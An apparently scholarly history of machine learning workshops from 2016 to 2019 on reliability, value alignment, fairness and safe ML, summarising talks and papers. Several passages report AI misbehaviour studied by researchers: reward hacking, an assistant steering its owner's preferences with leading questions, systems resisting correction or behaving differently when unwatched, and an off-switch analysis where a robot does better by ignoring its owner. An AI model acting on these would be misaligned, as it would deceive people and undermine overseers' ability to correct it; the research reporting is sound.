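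**Adaptation** is about what to do after the world has changed. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different from the old ones, the developers have to retrain the program or correct for the difference. The organisers also asked how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new setting when it is unsure of its objective. New images alone do not raise that question. The agent may discover a course of action its designers never considered, with no instruction about whether they would want it, and more data of the old kind will not help.

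Monitoring is difficult even with present systems. If a program makes a million decisions a day and ten reviewers check 200 each, they see 0.2% of them. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 causes ten errors a day, and the reviewers will come across one about every 50 days. More reviewers would help, but much less if they couldn't understand the system's work, which is the long-term problem. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of training a system to produce, along with each action, a report that helps a less capable overseer judge it.

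### The programme in Barcelona

The timetable for 9 December 2016 listed seven half-hour talks, five fifteen-minute talks, posters and a closing discussion on what makes reliability hard in practice. NIPS printed an abstract only for Yishay Mansour's talk. The titles of the other talks indicate their subjects but not their arguments.

Martin Zinkevich and D. Sculley of Google went first, with rules for reliable machine learning and a scoring sheet for systems already in service, both meant for people running a product.

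Mansour spoke about robust inference, or drawing conclusions from observations that somebody may have falsified. He treated it as a zero-sum game between an adversary, who picks a way of corrupting the data from a finite list, and a predictor, who tries to work out the truth. In one version the adversary must choose before seeing the data, and in the other the adversary can see the data first.

The difference matters. Suppose three sensors are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, and the predictor goes with the majority. Without an adversary, the predictor is right 97.2% of the time. If the adversary has to choose one sensor in advance and reverse its reading, the figure falls to 82.8%. If it can see the three readings first, it can wait for a two-to-one vote and reverse one of the two matching readings, which lowers the figure to 75.6%.

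Mansour had efficient, nearly optimal strategies for both versions. He also considered a predictor that learns from clean examples but then faces corrupted ones. In that case, an ordinary training routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a given set of data is enough to build a nearly optimal defence. All of these results depend on knowing the list of possible corruptions, but spammers don't disclose theirs and no list can include unforeseen situations.

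Jennifer Hill compared automated and hand-made methods for working out what causes what, using lessons from a competition. Causes matter for reliability because a correlation can disappear when someone acts on it. Anqi Liu addressed covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Moritz Hardt's example of user names fits this description, since a real name is real in either culture and only the mix of names changes.

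Doug Tygar, a computer security researcher, spoke after lunch, followed by Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier confidently wrong. Goodfellow and two colleagues had offered an explanation in 2014 that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose a program scores an image by multiplying each of 150,000 numbers by a weight, either 0.01 or −0.01, and adding up the results. Changing each number by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the score by only about 0.04, because the effects mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the changes so that they all push the score the same way, moving it by 15 (150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01).

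The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers create such images during training and show them to the system with the correct labels. This helps more reliably against the kind of attack the developers used than against others.

Octavian Suciu followed with "Summoning Demons", a title that recalls Elon Musk's remark about AI. The talk was about bugs in machine learning software.

Anca Dragan of Berkeley gave a talk called "Learning Reliable Objectives", and she had a paper on a closely related subject at the main conference with Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel. In the classical approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person act and infers what the person wants, assuming that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, explained that the paper instead treats the person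 as trying to teach the machine.

Suppose a robot has to learn that its owner wants it to keep off a rug. The quickest way to the kitchen does not cross the rug, so an owner who walks straight there gives the robot no evidence. An owner who starts from the far side of the room and makes a conspicuous detour around the rug loses a few seconds but teaches the robot to avoid it. The paper treats this as a game in which the human and the robot want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is.

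Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford spoke about a new system for preventing mid-air collisions. The older system followed hand-written rules. For the new one, engineers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works backwards from a possible collision to find the best advice at every earlier moment. If a collision counts as 10,000 times worse than a needless alert, the system should issue an alert when doing so would reduce the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. A lower threshold would produce more alerts, and pilots might start to ignore them.

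Kochenderfer's problem had a clearer goal than Dragan's. Everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide, so the engineers could focus on computing the advice and validating it. Dragan's robot starts without a specification of what people want.

In the last two short talks, Okke Schrijvers discussed predictions from experts who may have selfish reasons to misreport their beliefs, and Sculley returned to discuss a debugging tool.

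Long-term safety was easier to find among the papers. Krakovna picked out three from the workshop. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied a machine that learns its goal while already earning rewards, and so may have an incentive to influence what it learns. For example, an assistant that finds coffee easier to make than tea might ask a leading question: "You'd like coffee, wouldn't you?" Zachary Lipton and colleagues addressed systems that learn to avoid a disaster, forget about it because they no longer encounter it, and then repeat it. They proposed a separate "fear" model that keeps estimating how close the system is to catastrophe.

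In the third paper, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell asked whether robots should have off switches. Suppose a robot's proposed action has a 60% chance of benefiting its owner by 10 and a 40% chance of harming her by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 if the owner always judges correctly, so the robot has good reason to let her stop it. But if she judges wrongly 40% of the time, asking is also worth only 2 (0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10), and if she errs more often, the robot does more good by ignoring her. Ian Kerr had raised much the same difficulty at the 2015 symposium with his example of a doctor who overrules a better-informed program.

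### A shared problem, or acceptable wording?

CSER said it helped pay for the Barcelona workshop because such events embedded safety in the wider field. It counted 29 papers "in AI safety" there. That is a plausible total for all the papers at a one-day workshop, so CSER may have counted every one, including Sculley's debugging tool. Krakovna gave three papers only as examples, but she was using a much narrower idea of safety.

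"Reliability" was arguably a respectable name for an agenda that many machine learning researchers still found embarrassing. MIRI staff helped to organise the first workshop, and two of the three sponsors of the second existed largely because of worries about advanced AI. The day before the ICML workshop, Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Steinhardt co-wrote. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that earlier discussion had been mostly "hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. People with that aim had good reason to use the vocabulary of engineering. Two of the organisers later made their concerns explicit. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how technical research could improve humanity's chances of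 survival.

But this account explains the programme poorly. Organisers who wanted only a cover would probably not have given most of the day to software checklists, causal inference and aircraft. Of the twelve talks in Barcelona, only Dragan's clearly belonged to a line of research that long-term safety researchers claimed as their own. The organisers also concealed little. The call named its sponsors, one of which has "existential risk" in its name, and stated the concern about systems too large for people to monitor.

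Reliability was a real problem, whatever the organisers' motives for choosing it, and it also attracted people with no stake in the long-term safety agenda. Saria and Subbaswamy's *Tutorial* (2019) taught it to fairness researchers, starting from bank loans, prison sentences and hiring, and connected it with fairness and transparency. In 2025 a NeurIPS workshop was still dealing with shifting data, corrupted data and users who game algorithms (NeurIPS, *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, 2025).

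The shared use of "reliable" obscured a change in meaning. The organisers opened by asking whether a system that had performed well would continue to do so, which assumes that somebody can tell it performed well. In a research agenda for MIRI, Taylor (2016) asked how a system could "reliably" look for a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. Here a reliable system is one that does what people meant. A system with a badly chosen objective can pass every test of consistent performance for years and still not do what people meant.

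Fairness also fits awkwardly under reliability, because a program that has learned old prejudices can work reliably and still be unfair. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) grouped fairness with reward hacking under "specification", separate from robustness. Specification problems such as reward hacking were therefore the part of long-term safety that fitted these workshops least well, and they had the most in common with fairness research.

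### Alignment under its own name

Value alignment got its own workshop at NIPS on 9 December 2017, exactly a year after the reliability workshop in Barcelona. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues wrote openly of "value alignment" and of systems that match "the values and goals of society at large". Value learning had been one heading in the 2016 call about reliability, but in 2017 reliability was one of three headings under alignment.

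Hadrien Hendrikx opened with safe interruptibility for groups of learning machines, one of the subjects Shane Legg had recommended in 2015. A machine that nobody interrupts can still learn from what happens when people interrupt the others. Liu returned with more on covariate shift, and Goodfellow with "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI". Robustness and alignment are closely linked because, if a neural network supplies a system's rewards, a system searching for high rewards is also searching for inputs on which the network is wrong, much as an attacker would.

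Satinder Singh of Michigan spoke about side effects. He considered a robot that knows its task but not what else in the house it is allowed to disturb, and that can ask only a few questions. His title names the rule for choosing the questions, minimax regret, which keeps the worst possible shortfall as small as possible.

Suppose a job takes the robot 20 minutes if it touches nothing, 12 if it may cross the rug and 5 if it may move some boxes. It can ask one question, and it won't disturb anything without permission. It should ask about the boxes, because if the answer is no, it loses at most the 8 minutes it might have saved by crossing the rug. If it asks about the rug instead and the answer is no, it could lose 15 minutes, because it might have been allowed to move the boxes.

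Christiano's talk was "Learning from Human Feedback" and Leike's was "Learning Reward Functions". Earlier in 2017, they and several colleagues had published a method for teaching tasks that people can recognise but not easily define, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If one clip scores 2 points more than the other, the predicted chance that the person will choose it is 88%. The robot then practises to raise its score. AI companies later used the same approach to train chatbots.

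A method like this can only be as good as the choices it learns from. Owain Evans of Oxford addressed this problem in "Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment". People can give thousands of quick judgments but few considered ones, and what they would conclude after a day's thought is often the more useful guide. Evans hoped to predict considered judgments from many quick ones and a few considered ones. This should work when thinking longer changes people's minds in a regular way, but quick judgments offer little to learn from when longer thought turns up a consideration nobody had noticed.

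Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, was the only speaker from outside computer science. She spoke on "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", and she and Hadfield-Menell published a paper with the same title the next year. They compared designing a reward to writing an employment contract. Every contract has gaps because an employer cannot foresee every situation, describe all those she does foresee, or prove in court everything that happened. Paying only for what is easy to measure can make matters worse, because the worker then neglects everything else.

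Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each box it delivers, and a vase is in its way. The robot would deliver five fewer boxes if it went round the vase, and it loses no points for knocking it over because nobody thought to include a penalty. A human worker with the same contract would go round, even though it doesn't mention vases either, because people know that their employer would object, that colleagues would think badly of them and that a court might read an obligation of ordinary care into the agreement.

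Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell concluded that designers should not expect to write a complete reward and should look for ways to give machines access to what fills the gaps in human contracts. A robot could then predict what its community would disapprove of and treat that disapproval as a penalty. The comparison with contracts explains well why even careful designers normally misspecify rewards. It is less reassuring about very capable systems, because courts and colleagues influence people who have something to lose and cannot easily escape them.

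A fairness researcher might also have objected that communities have often disapproved of the wrong things, so a robot that accurately predicted what the people around it would punish could learn their prejudices too. Hardt had made a similar point about data in 2014.

### How much fairness research was there?

The programmes of the four workshops contain very little on fairness or discrimination. No call or printed description mentions either, and neither do any of the 22 talk titles from Barcelona and Long Beach. Liu's work on covariate shift came closest, since a shift in the inputs may well be a shift from one group of people to another, but the titles do not mention that connection. Kumar's list of subjects for ICML 2016 includes nothing on fairness. The ICML 2017 booklet describes that year's workshop but gives no timetable for it, though it does for several others.

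It is less clear whether any posters dealt with discrimination or fairness. Krakovna chose her three papers for their relevance to long-term safety, so she had no reason to mention one on discrimination. For 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named twelve poster presenters but not their subjects. One presenter, Candice Schumann, later published on fairness in automated hiring, so her poster may have been about fairness.

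Other sessions at the same conferences covered related topics. At ICML 2016, workshops on privacy and on interpretability met on the same day as the reliability workshop. Krakovna noted that a symposium on machine learning and the law and another workshop on interpretability dealt with near-term issues at NIPS 2016. Weller also helped to organise the symposium, as Weller's page *Adrian Weller* shows.

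In Sydney, Weller also helped run an interpretability workshop the day before the reliability workshop. He gave a talk there on transparency and the harm it can do, and said in his abstract that he would connect the subject to privacy, fairness and trust.

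## Did the 2018 NeurIPS workshop on ethical, social and governance issues include long-term safety?

The Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI, held in Montreal on Friday 7 December 2018, was mostly about fairness research, which was nearly absent from the reliability and alignment workshops. Long-term safety does not appear in any of the workshop's talk titles or abstracts in NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018). It could still have come up, since the workshop's name was broad enough to cover it and the event included more than talks.

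The nine organisers were Chloé Bakalar, Sarah Bird, Tiberio Caetano, Edward Felten, Dario Garcia-Garcia, Isabel Kloumann, Finnian Lattimore, Sendhil Mullainathan and D. Sculley. Felten had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop and Sculley at the reliability workshop in Barcelona.

The workshop's organizers set three themes. Under theory, they asked how different measures of fairness relate to one another and whether moral philosophy can help people choose between them. Under tools and applications, they wanted real cases and software for finding or reducing bias. The third theme was regulation, particularly the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which had taken effect that May.

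The description of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* ends with a passage that seems to be copied from the organisers' application. In it, they called their workshop a complement to "the FATML proposal", offered to link the two, and said that both teams thought there was enough material for more than two days. The workshop book lists no FAT/ML workshop on either day. Places were scarce, so the committee may have accepted only one of the two, or FAT/ML's organisers may have withdrawn.

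The organisers intended to address "larger ethical issues" and leave fairness, accountability and transparency mostly to FAT/ML, but their programme was largely about those three subjects.

### Simple rules and opaque models

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, opened with the problem of ranking applicants and taking the best. He warned in his abstract that a preference for simple rules, perhaps because people find them easier to understand, can harm disadvantaged groups. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that for any simple rule, there is a more complicated one that picks better applicants and more applicants from the disadvantaged group. They also proved that simplifying a rule creates an incentive to use group membership against that group, even if none existed before.

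To see how the incentive arises, suppose a university has 200 applicants with equally good grades, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Applicants who took advanced maths can expect a final mark of 90 and the others 60, regardless of group. In group A, 80 took it, but in group B only 40 did, because their schools seldom offer it.

If the university considers both grades and maths, it learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it simplifies its rule by ignoring maths, group membership becomes useful, because group A's expected average is 84 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60) and group B's is 72 (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60). A university with 100 places that cared only about marks would then give them all to group A, admitting 20 people who can expect a 60 and turning away 40 from group B who can expect a 90.

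If the university draws lots among all applicants, the average mark is 78 and group B gets about 50 places. Admitting only people who took advanced maths raises the average to 90 but cuts group B's share to about 33 places. The university could improve on the lottery in both respects by first admitting the 40 people in group B who took advanced maths, then drawing lots for the other 60 places. The average would be 81, and group B would get 62 or 63 places. But this rule treats people with identical records differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

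Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research then argued for models that people can read. He planned to describe a case in which a readable model had exposed patterns in the data that would have made an opaque one dangerous. This was probably his well-known example of a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was true in the hospital's records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment.

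In 2015, Yann LeCun suggested better transfer learning as an alternative to interpretability. That would not obviously help here, because the misleading pattern may hold in every hospital that treats asthma patients quickly. Caruana also proposed training a readable model to imitate an opaque one, so that people can look for bias in the copy, but this works only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

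Kleinberg and Caruana disagreed less than it might seem. Kleinberg was concerned about rules that leave out relevant facts, and a readable model can include many facts as long as people can see what each one contributes. In the university example, the rule "start at 60 and add 30 for advanced maths" is very easy to read and removes the incentive to discriminate.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

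Hoda Heidari asked what machine learning researchers could learn from economists, who have argued for decades about how to measure inequality and when it is unjust. One of her suggestions was to judge an algorithm with a social welfare function, a formula that adds up people's benefits but can give more weight to those who have little. For example, the formula might add the square roots of the benefits. A system that gives one person 9 and another 1 would then score 4 (3 + 1). A system that gives each of them 4 would also score 4 (2 + 2), although its total benefit is 8 instead of 10. The choice of formula determines how much total benefit a designer should give up for a more equal result.

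She also treated existing definitions of fairness as special cases of equality of opportunity, as *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) does. Broadly, equality of opportunity means that people's prospects should depend on what they can fairly be held responsible for, and not on circumstances such as race or family background. One common definition of fairness requires a bank to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, which makes repayment the basis for equal treatment. It doesn't protect someone who defaults because no relative could help during an illness. Whether that is fair is a moral question that testing the software can't answer.

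Three shorter talks filled the rest of the morning. One introduced "BriarPatches", patches that a user can add to an image to hide a sensitive attribute from a classifier that someone else has already trained. Most earlier methods were available only to the classifier's developers.

The next talk applied Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' rule of treating similar people similarly to decisions made at different times. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant in January, learns more about who repays, and approves a very similar applicant in June. This breaks "fairness across time", because the January applicant was treated worse than the June one, but it satisfies "fairness in hindsight", which compares people only with those who came before them. The speakers reported that a decision-maker's average loss can shrink towards zero as it learns under fairness in hindsight, but that some loss may remain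 under fairness across time however long it learns.

The third talk, *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019), distinguished "inside" explanations, which help experts debug and validate a system, from the "outside" explanations that regulators and the public need. Existing methods were much better at producing the first kind. Knowing which part of a network responded to an image may satisfy an engineer, but that kind of detail tells a rejected applicant very little about the decision.

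### Companies, governments and courts

After lunch, Hanna Wallach reported on what people who build commercial systems need to make them fairer. She and her colleagues had interviewed 35 practitioners from 19 teams at 10 companies and anonymously surveyed another 267. The answers only partly matched the solutions in the academic literature. In the full study, interviewees more often tried to fix a problem by changing their data, whereas researchers had concentrated on changing the algorithm. One reason to add a survey is that the interviews could not show how common each difficulty was across the industry. However, people who answer a survey about fairness probably care about it more than most.

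Roel Dobbe was more suspicious of the demand for tools. Companies had begun to market fairness measures as a quick fix, and the engineering association IEEE was developing certificates for reducing algorithmic bias. Dobbe thought these together encouraged a "checkbox recipe". A government agency might buy a certified product and still have nobody accountable for its decisions. He accepted that the measures were useful for diagnosis, and proposed combining them with algorithmic impact assessments, in which an agency examines the likely effects of a system in its actual setting. Dobbe discussed governance more than any other invited speaker.

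Manuel Gomez Rodriguez proposed choosing which human expert decides each case, to make the decisions as a whole more accurate and fairer. Courts and other institutions often assign cases at random, although some experts are less accurate than others or biased against a particular group. If one judge is unusually harsh towards young defendants, for example, the court could send most of them to her colleagues. To find out which judges are harsh, the court would occasionally have to give a judge a case mainly to learn from her decision, which is hard on that defendant.

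This is somewhat relevant to human control over machines, because how useful a robot's off switch is, as in Smitha Milli and colleagues' paper, depends on its owner's judgment. Gomez Rodriguez offered a way to learn about errors of judgment, but he applied it to judges, police officers and academics, and his abstract does not mention advanced AI.

### Did "governance" leave room for long-term work?

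Judging by its published programme, the workshop did not include long-term safety. All nine abstracts, six for invited talks and three for contributed talks, concern systems or institutions that already existed.

The organisers arguably left room for long-term safety. They asked what the ethics of today is and "what will it be in the future", and observed that a single decision can now affect billions of people. In their call for papers, *WESGAI-18* (2018), they renamed the third theme "Policy and Governance" and asked for the fundamental principles of an ethical approach to AI. A paper on how governments should prepare for much more capable systems would have fitted that description.

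The detailed questions in the call suggest that the workshop did not focus on long-term safety. The organisers asked how companies were responding to the GDPR, what algorithmic decisions meant for existing laws, and how to protect people without discouraging innovation. They could have invited longer-term work. Earlier in 2018, the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) had accepted a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of an AI race, according to AIES's *Accepted Papers*. The organisers' choice of speakers is better evidence of what they meant by governance than one sentence about the future.

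The organizers' choice of speakers changed after the call, which had announced Jason Schultz, of New York University's law school and the AI Now Institute, and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley. Neither has a talk in the workshop book, which instead includes talks by Heidari and Dobbe, whom the call did not mention. Schultz and Mulligan were known for work on technology law and privacy, so their talks would probably have strengthened the part on regulation but added nothing on long-term safety.

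The organisers gave long-term safety no place of its own, but a panellist or someone in the audience could have raised it in the discussion that closed the day, and some of the posters could have been about it. NeurIPS's *Discussion Panel* (2018) does not name the panellists, and neither does the workshop book. NeurIPS's *Posters 1* (2018) names eleven presenters, including Leilani Gilpin and Nathaniel Fruchter from the talk on explanations, but gives no titles, and NeurIPS's *Posters 2* (2018) names nobody.

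AIES had a deliberately broader programme. Its *Sessions (Preliminary)* lists a session on value alignment just before one on bias and fairness. The first included Ryan Carey's paper on "incorrigibility", the problem of a system that resists correction by people. Each session had four ten-minute talks and then a twenty-minute panel of that session's authors, so the two communities shared a programme but their authors were on separate panels.

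### Where safety researchers met that week

In 2018, a year after the "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" workshop, no NeurIPS workshop had "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Several organisers of the earlier workshops ran sessions on other subjects. Adrian Weller helped organise one on privacy and Anca Dragan helped organise one on transport, both on the Saturday.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped organise all four reliability and alignment workshops, was one of five organisers of the Workshop on Security in Machine Learning. It met on the same Friday as the ethics workshop, in a different room. The organisers said in NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* that they wanted to connect security with accountability and the social side of misuse. Most of the talks were technical, on subjects such as defending a system against corrupted training data or proving that small changes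 to an input cannot mislead it.

One talk, "Rigorous Agent Evaluation: An Adversarial Approach to Uncover Catastrophic Failures", came close to the concerns of long-term safety researchers. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 runs, testers who choose situations at random need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The researchers instead used what they had learned from weaker versions of the same system to search for the situations most likely to cause one. This helps only if the stronger version fails in similar ways, and a serious worry about testing far more capable AI is that it may not.

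The security workshop had a wider mix of speakers than the ethics workshop. danah boyd, who studies technology and society, gave a keynote on a "sociotechnical approach" to security (Microsoft, 2018), followed by a talk on law and adversarial machine learning. Allan Dafoe, a long-term governance researcher, had spoken at a similar security workshop the year before, in a session on society that Steinhardt chaired.

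The timetables made it difficult to attend both events. boyd's talk began at eleven, during the ethics workshop's poster session, so an attendee could have left the posters to hear most of it. But at two o'clock, anyone interested in both fairness and catastrophic failures had to choose between Wallach and the talk on agent evaluation.

Safety researchers also met outside the official programme, at an "AI safety unconference" alongside NeurIPS. Participants in an unconference supply most of the content, through discussion groups and short talks. Stuart Armstrong, whose work on machines that influence their own goals had featured in Barcelona, attended either this one or its successor in 2019, and praised the chance to meet other people in the field. An informal gathering may have suited safety researchers better than a workshop, but fairness researchers at the conference were unlikely to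 meet them there by chance.

Stuart Russell discussed ethics and governance on a panel that had no connection with NeurIPS. Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated the same day as the workshop, presents the panel, which included Bart Selman, Francesca Rossi and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. They discussed a three-year project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that had covered safety procedures and engineering as well as legal and ethical oversight.

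The Future of Life Institute, which is known for its work on long-term AI safety, also took an interest in present-day problems. Its highlights of NeurIPS 2018 opened with an item on racial bias in AI. The next item covered Joelle Pineau's keynote, in which she complained that researchers were training their agents in environments much less varied than the real world.

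## What happened in 2019 when organisers set out to join fairness and safety?

At NeurIPS in December 2018, fairness researchers and safety researchers had met in different rooms. On 6 May 2019, the organisers of "Safe Machine Learning", a workshop in New Orleans, tried to bring them together. The workshop was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a third large machine learning conference, which was hosting workshops on separate topics for the first time. Krakovna, who helped organise the workshop, said one of the main goals was to bring together near-term and long-term safety researchers. Her seven co-organisers included Adrian Weller and Silvia Chiappa, who worked on fairness at DeepMind. ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019) lists four of the eight organisers as DeepMind employees.

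### Why fairness went under "specification"

The organisers sorted safety problems into three areas, a scheme they credited to Ortega and colleagues.

| Area | Meaning | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | defining the purpose of a system | reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
| Robustness | designing a system to withstand disturbances | adaptation, verification, worst-case performance, safe exploration |
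| Assurance | monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during use | interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Fairness had not always been classed as a specification problem. Shahar Avin of CSER used two of the same headings in a Cambridge lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, in March 2018. Avin (2018) listed four specification problems, none of which was discrimination: interruptibility, side effects, reward gaming and the absent supervisor (systems that behave differently when nobody is watching).

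The argument for joining fairness and safety is that unfairness and reward hacking can both start when developers can't score a system on what they really want, so they score it on something they can measure. The abstract of *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICML tutorial given a month later, calls such objectives "only surrogates of desired ones". Its two examples are training on data with historical biases and measuring the progress of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

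Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts commit a theft each year. Police patrol the first district more heavily and arrest 60% of its thieves, against 20% in the second. A program that learns from arrest records will put the risk of theft at 6% in the first district and 2% in the second. It predicts arrests very well, but the developers wanted it to predict thefts. Similarly, a robot that earns a point for each handful of dirt it picks up may empty its bin onto the floor and pick the dirt up again. Both systems do well on the measure their developers chose, so more data of the same kind won't fix either one.

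A better program for predicting arrests gets closer to 6% and 2%, and once it reaches those figures it can't improve any further, but a cleverer robot can keep finding new ways to score. The organisers had this in mind when they wrote, in ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, that many safety problems would probably get worse with more advanced systems.

Some fairness problems belong under robustness rather than specification. In their question about fairness, the organisers mentioned sampling bias, which means that the data represent some people badly. Moritz Hardt's classifier for user names had a good objective but too few examples from one culture.

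### Speakers and papers in New Orleans

Each area had one invited talk and one contributed talk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, who both worked on alignment, gave the talks on specification. On robustness, Ian Goodfellow argued for defences that change over time and asked colleagues to consider attackers who do more than alter an image very slightly. Avraham Ruderman presented a search for simple mazes in which a trained agent unexpectedly fails to find the goal.

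Cynthia Rudin, the invited speaker on assurance, argued that making a model interpretable need not make it less accurate, a trade-off that panellists had debated at the 2015 symposium. Rudin had built readable models for predicting reoffending, so her talk was probably the closest to fairness research. In the contributed talk on assurance, Beomsu Kim explained why adversarial training makes it easier to see which parts of an image a network relies on.

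The organisers accepted 35 papers. Krakovna counted 14 on adversarial examples, five on long-term safety, five on interpretability and only two on fairness. About half of the near-term submissions had been on adversarial examples, so the imbalance began with the submissions. Fairness researchers had less reason to submit because the workshop published no formal proceedings, and by then they had their own conference, which published them.

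Judging by the titles in *Accepted papers*, one of the two papers Krakovna meant was probably about generating artificial datasets with fairness properties. The other was probably "Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy" by Fereshte Khani, Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, which was about measuring how much worse a system performs for some group than for the whole population.

This is hard because a search through every possible group will find a group of one person whom the system got wrong, with an error rate of 100%. The remedy is to give small groups less weight, and the choice of weights determines how much a small minority counts. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, but it is 40% for a group that makes up 1% of the population and 16% for a group that makes up 25%. Each group's score is its weight multiplied by the number of percentage points by which its error rate exceeds the overall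 rate. If the weight is the group's share of the population, the small group scores 0.3 (0.01 × 30) and the large one 1.5 (0.25 × 6). If the weight is the square root of that share, both score 3.

Khani and her colleagues related their measure both to fairness between groups and to robustness when the make-up of the population changes. The organisers were looking for this sort of overlap. A third paper was about what rejected applicants could realistically change to get a different decision. That would interest many fairness researchers, though Krakovna probably counted the paper under interpretability.

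The long-term papers were few but varied. Krueger and colleagues studied systems with a hidden incentive to make their own task easier. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the prediction easier by waking her early, when she nearly always does. Fairness researchers knew a related problem from policing, where a program sends officers to a district, they make more arrests there, and the arrests seem to confirm the prediction. The police program is not rewarded for changing the district, whereas the training in Krueger's experiments rewarded such changes. The paper also showed how to avoid this.

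Ryan Carey tested quantilization, a way of limiting how hard a system pursues a faulty score. The system picks at random from the best-scoring part, say the top tenth, of the range of actions a person might take. If a person would use some bizarre trick once in 10,000 attempts, the system will use it at most once in 1,000. Carey altered several standard test environments so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. The quantilizing agent earned more true reward in all of them than an ordinary learning agent or one that imitated people.

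Vanessa Kosoy proposed an agent that hands some decisions to an adviser to avoid traps it could not escape. Zac Kenton and colleagues studied how well agents avoid catastrophes in environments they had not seen in training. They found that combining several models helped, as did training a separate program to recognise and block catastrophic actions.

In the fifth paper, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments should require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which the government would supervise. Competing regulators might keep up with the technology better than a ministry, and could work across borders. But companies could shop for the most lenient regulator, so the proposal depends heavily on whether the government can distinguish regulators that are merely cheap from those that are lax.

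### What the panels concluded

Fairness was better represented in the day's two panels than in the talks, and both panels included people from the two communities. Chiappa moderated a 50-minute panel on overlaps between areas of safety, with Hadfield-Menell, Rudin, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who had studied bail decisions with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. Krakovna moderated the other, on research priorities, with Goodfellow, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and Ray Jiang, who had worked with Chiappa on fair classification. Roughly 100 people attended during the day.

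According to Krakovna's summary, the main conclusion about overlaps was that progress on interpretability would help with every safety problem. But there was also a warning that near-term and long-term problems may be alike and still need different solutions. For example, a company can check a hiring program by having experienced recruiters review 1,000 of its decisions, because recruiters understand hiring. This would not work for a system whose plans were too complicated for any person to judge.

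The panel on priorities wanted more realistic threat models for adversarial attacks, and better cybersecurity. It recommended complex test environments for value alignment, such as the game *Minecraft*, where an agent might have to build something new without touching what is already there. It also recommended that social scientists have more say in formal definitions of fairness.

More fairness researchers took part as reviewers. ICLR (2019) names over 40 reviewers, including Solon Barocas, who had co-founded FAT/ML, and Josh Kroll, as well as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike from alignment. Reviewers can work without speaking to one another, so the list shows that Barocas was willing to help but not that he met any of the others.

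### The tutorial at ICML

In June, Chiappa and Leike gave a tutorial at ICML in Long Beach, also called "Safe Machine Learning". A tutorial is a harder test of a common scheme than a workshop, because the presenters have to present the material as one subject. They used the same three areas and focused mostly on specification, particularly fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. According to the ICML abstract, they hoped to start a discussion among researchers in different areas of safety.

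Chiappa and Leike put short-term and long-term problems on one chart. Avin had drawn a similar grid in his 2018 lecture, with the near and long term down the side and accidents and malicious use across the top. Fairness did not appear on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was one of his examples for near-term accidents, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was his entry for the long term. The box for long-term malicious use seems to hold only a sad face.

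Putting fairness and alignment on the same chart suggests that the two communities are doing earlier and later parts of one job. That is a weaker claim than the argument about surrogates, because solving the earlier problem might not help with the later one, even if both belong to the same field and differ only in date.

An attendee wrote about the tutorial the next day. Most of the notes in *[ICML 2019] Day 1* (2019) concern agents that exploit faulty rewards. The attendee thought such behaviour was easy to spot in a computer game but much harder in more abstract applications. The remedies included keeping a person in the loop, blocking obviously bad actions and proving mathematically that a network will behave properly.

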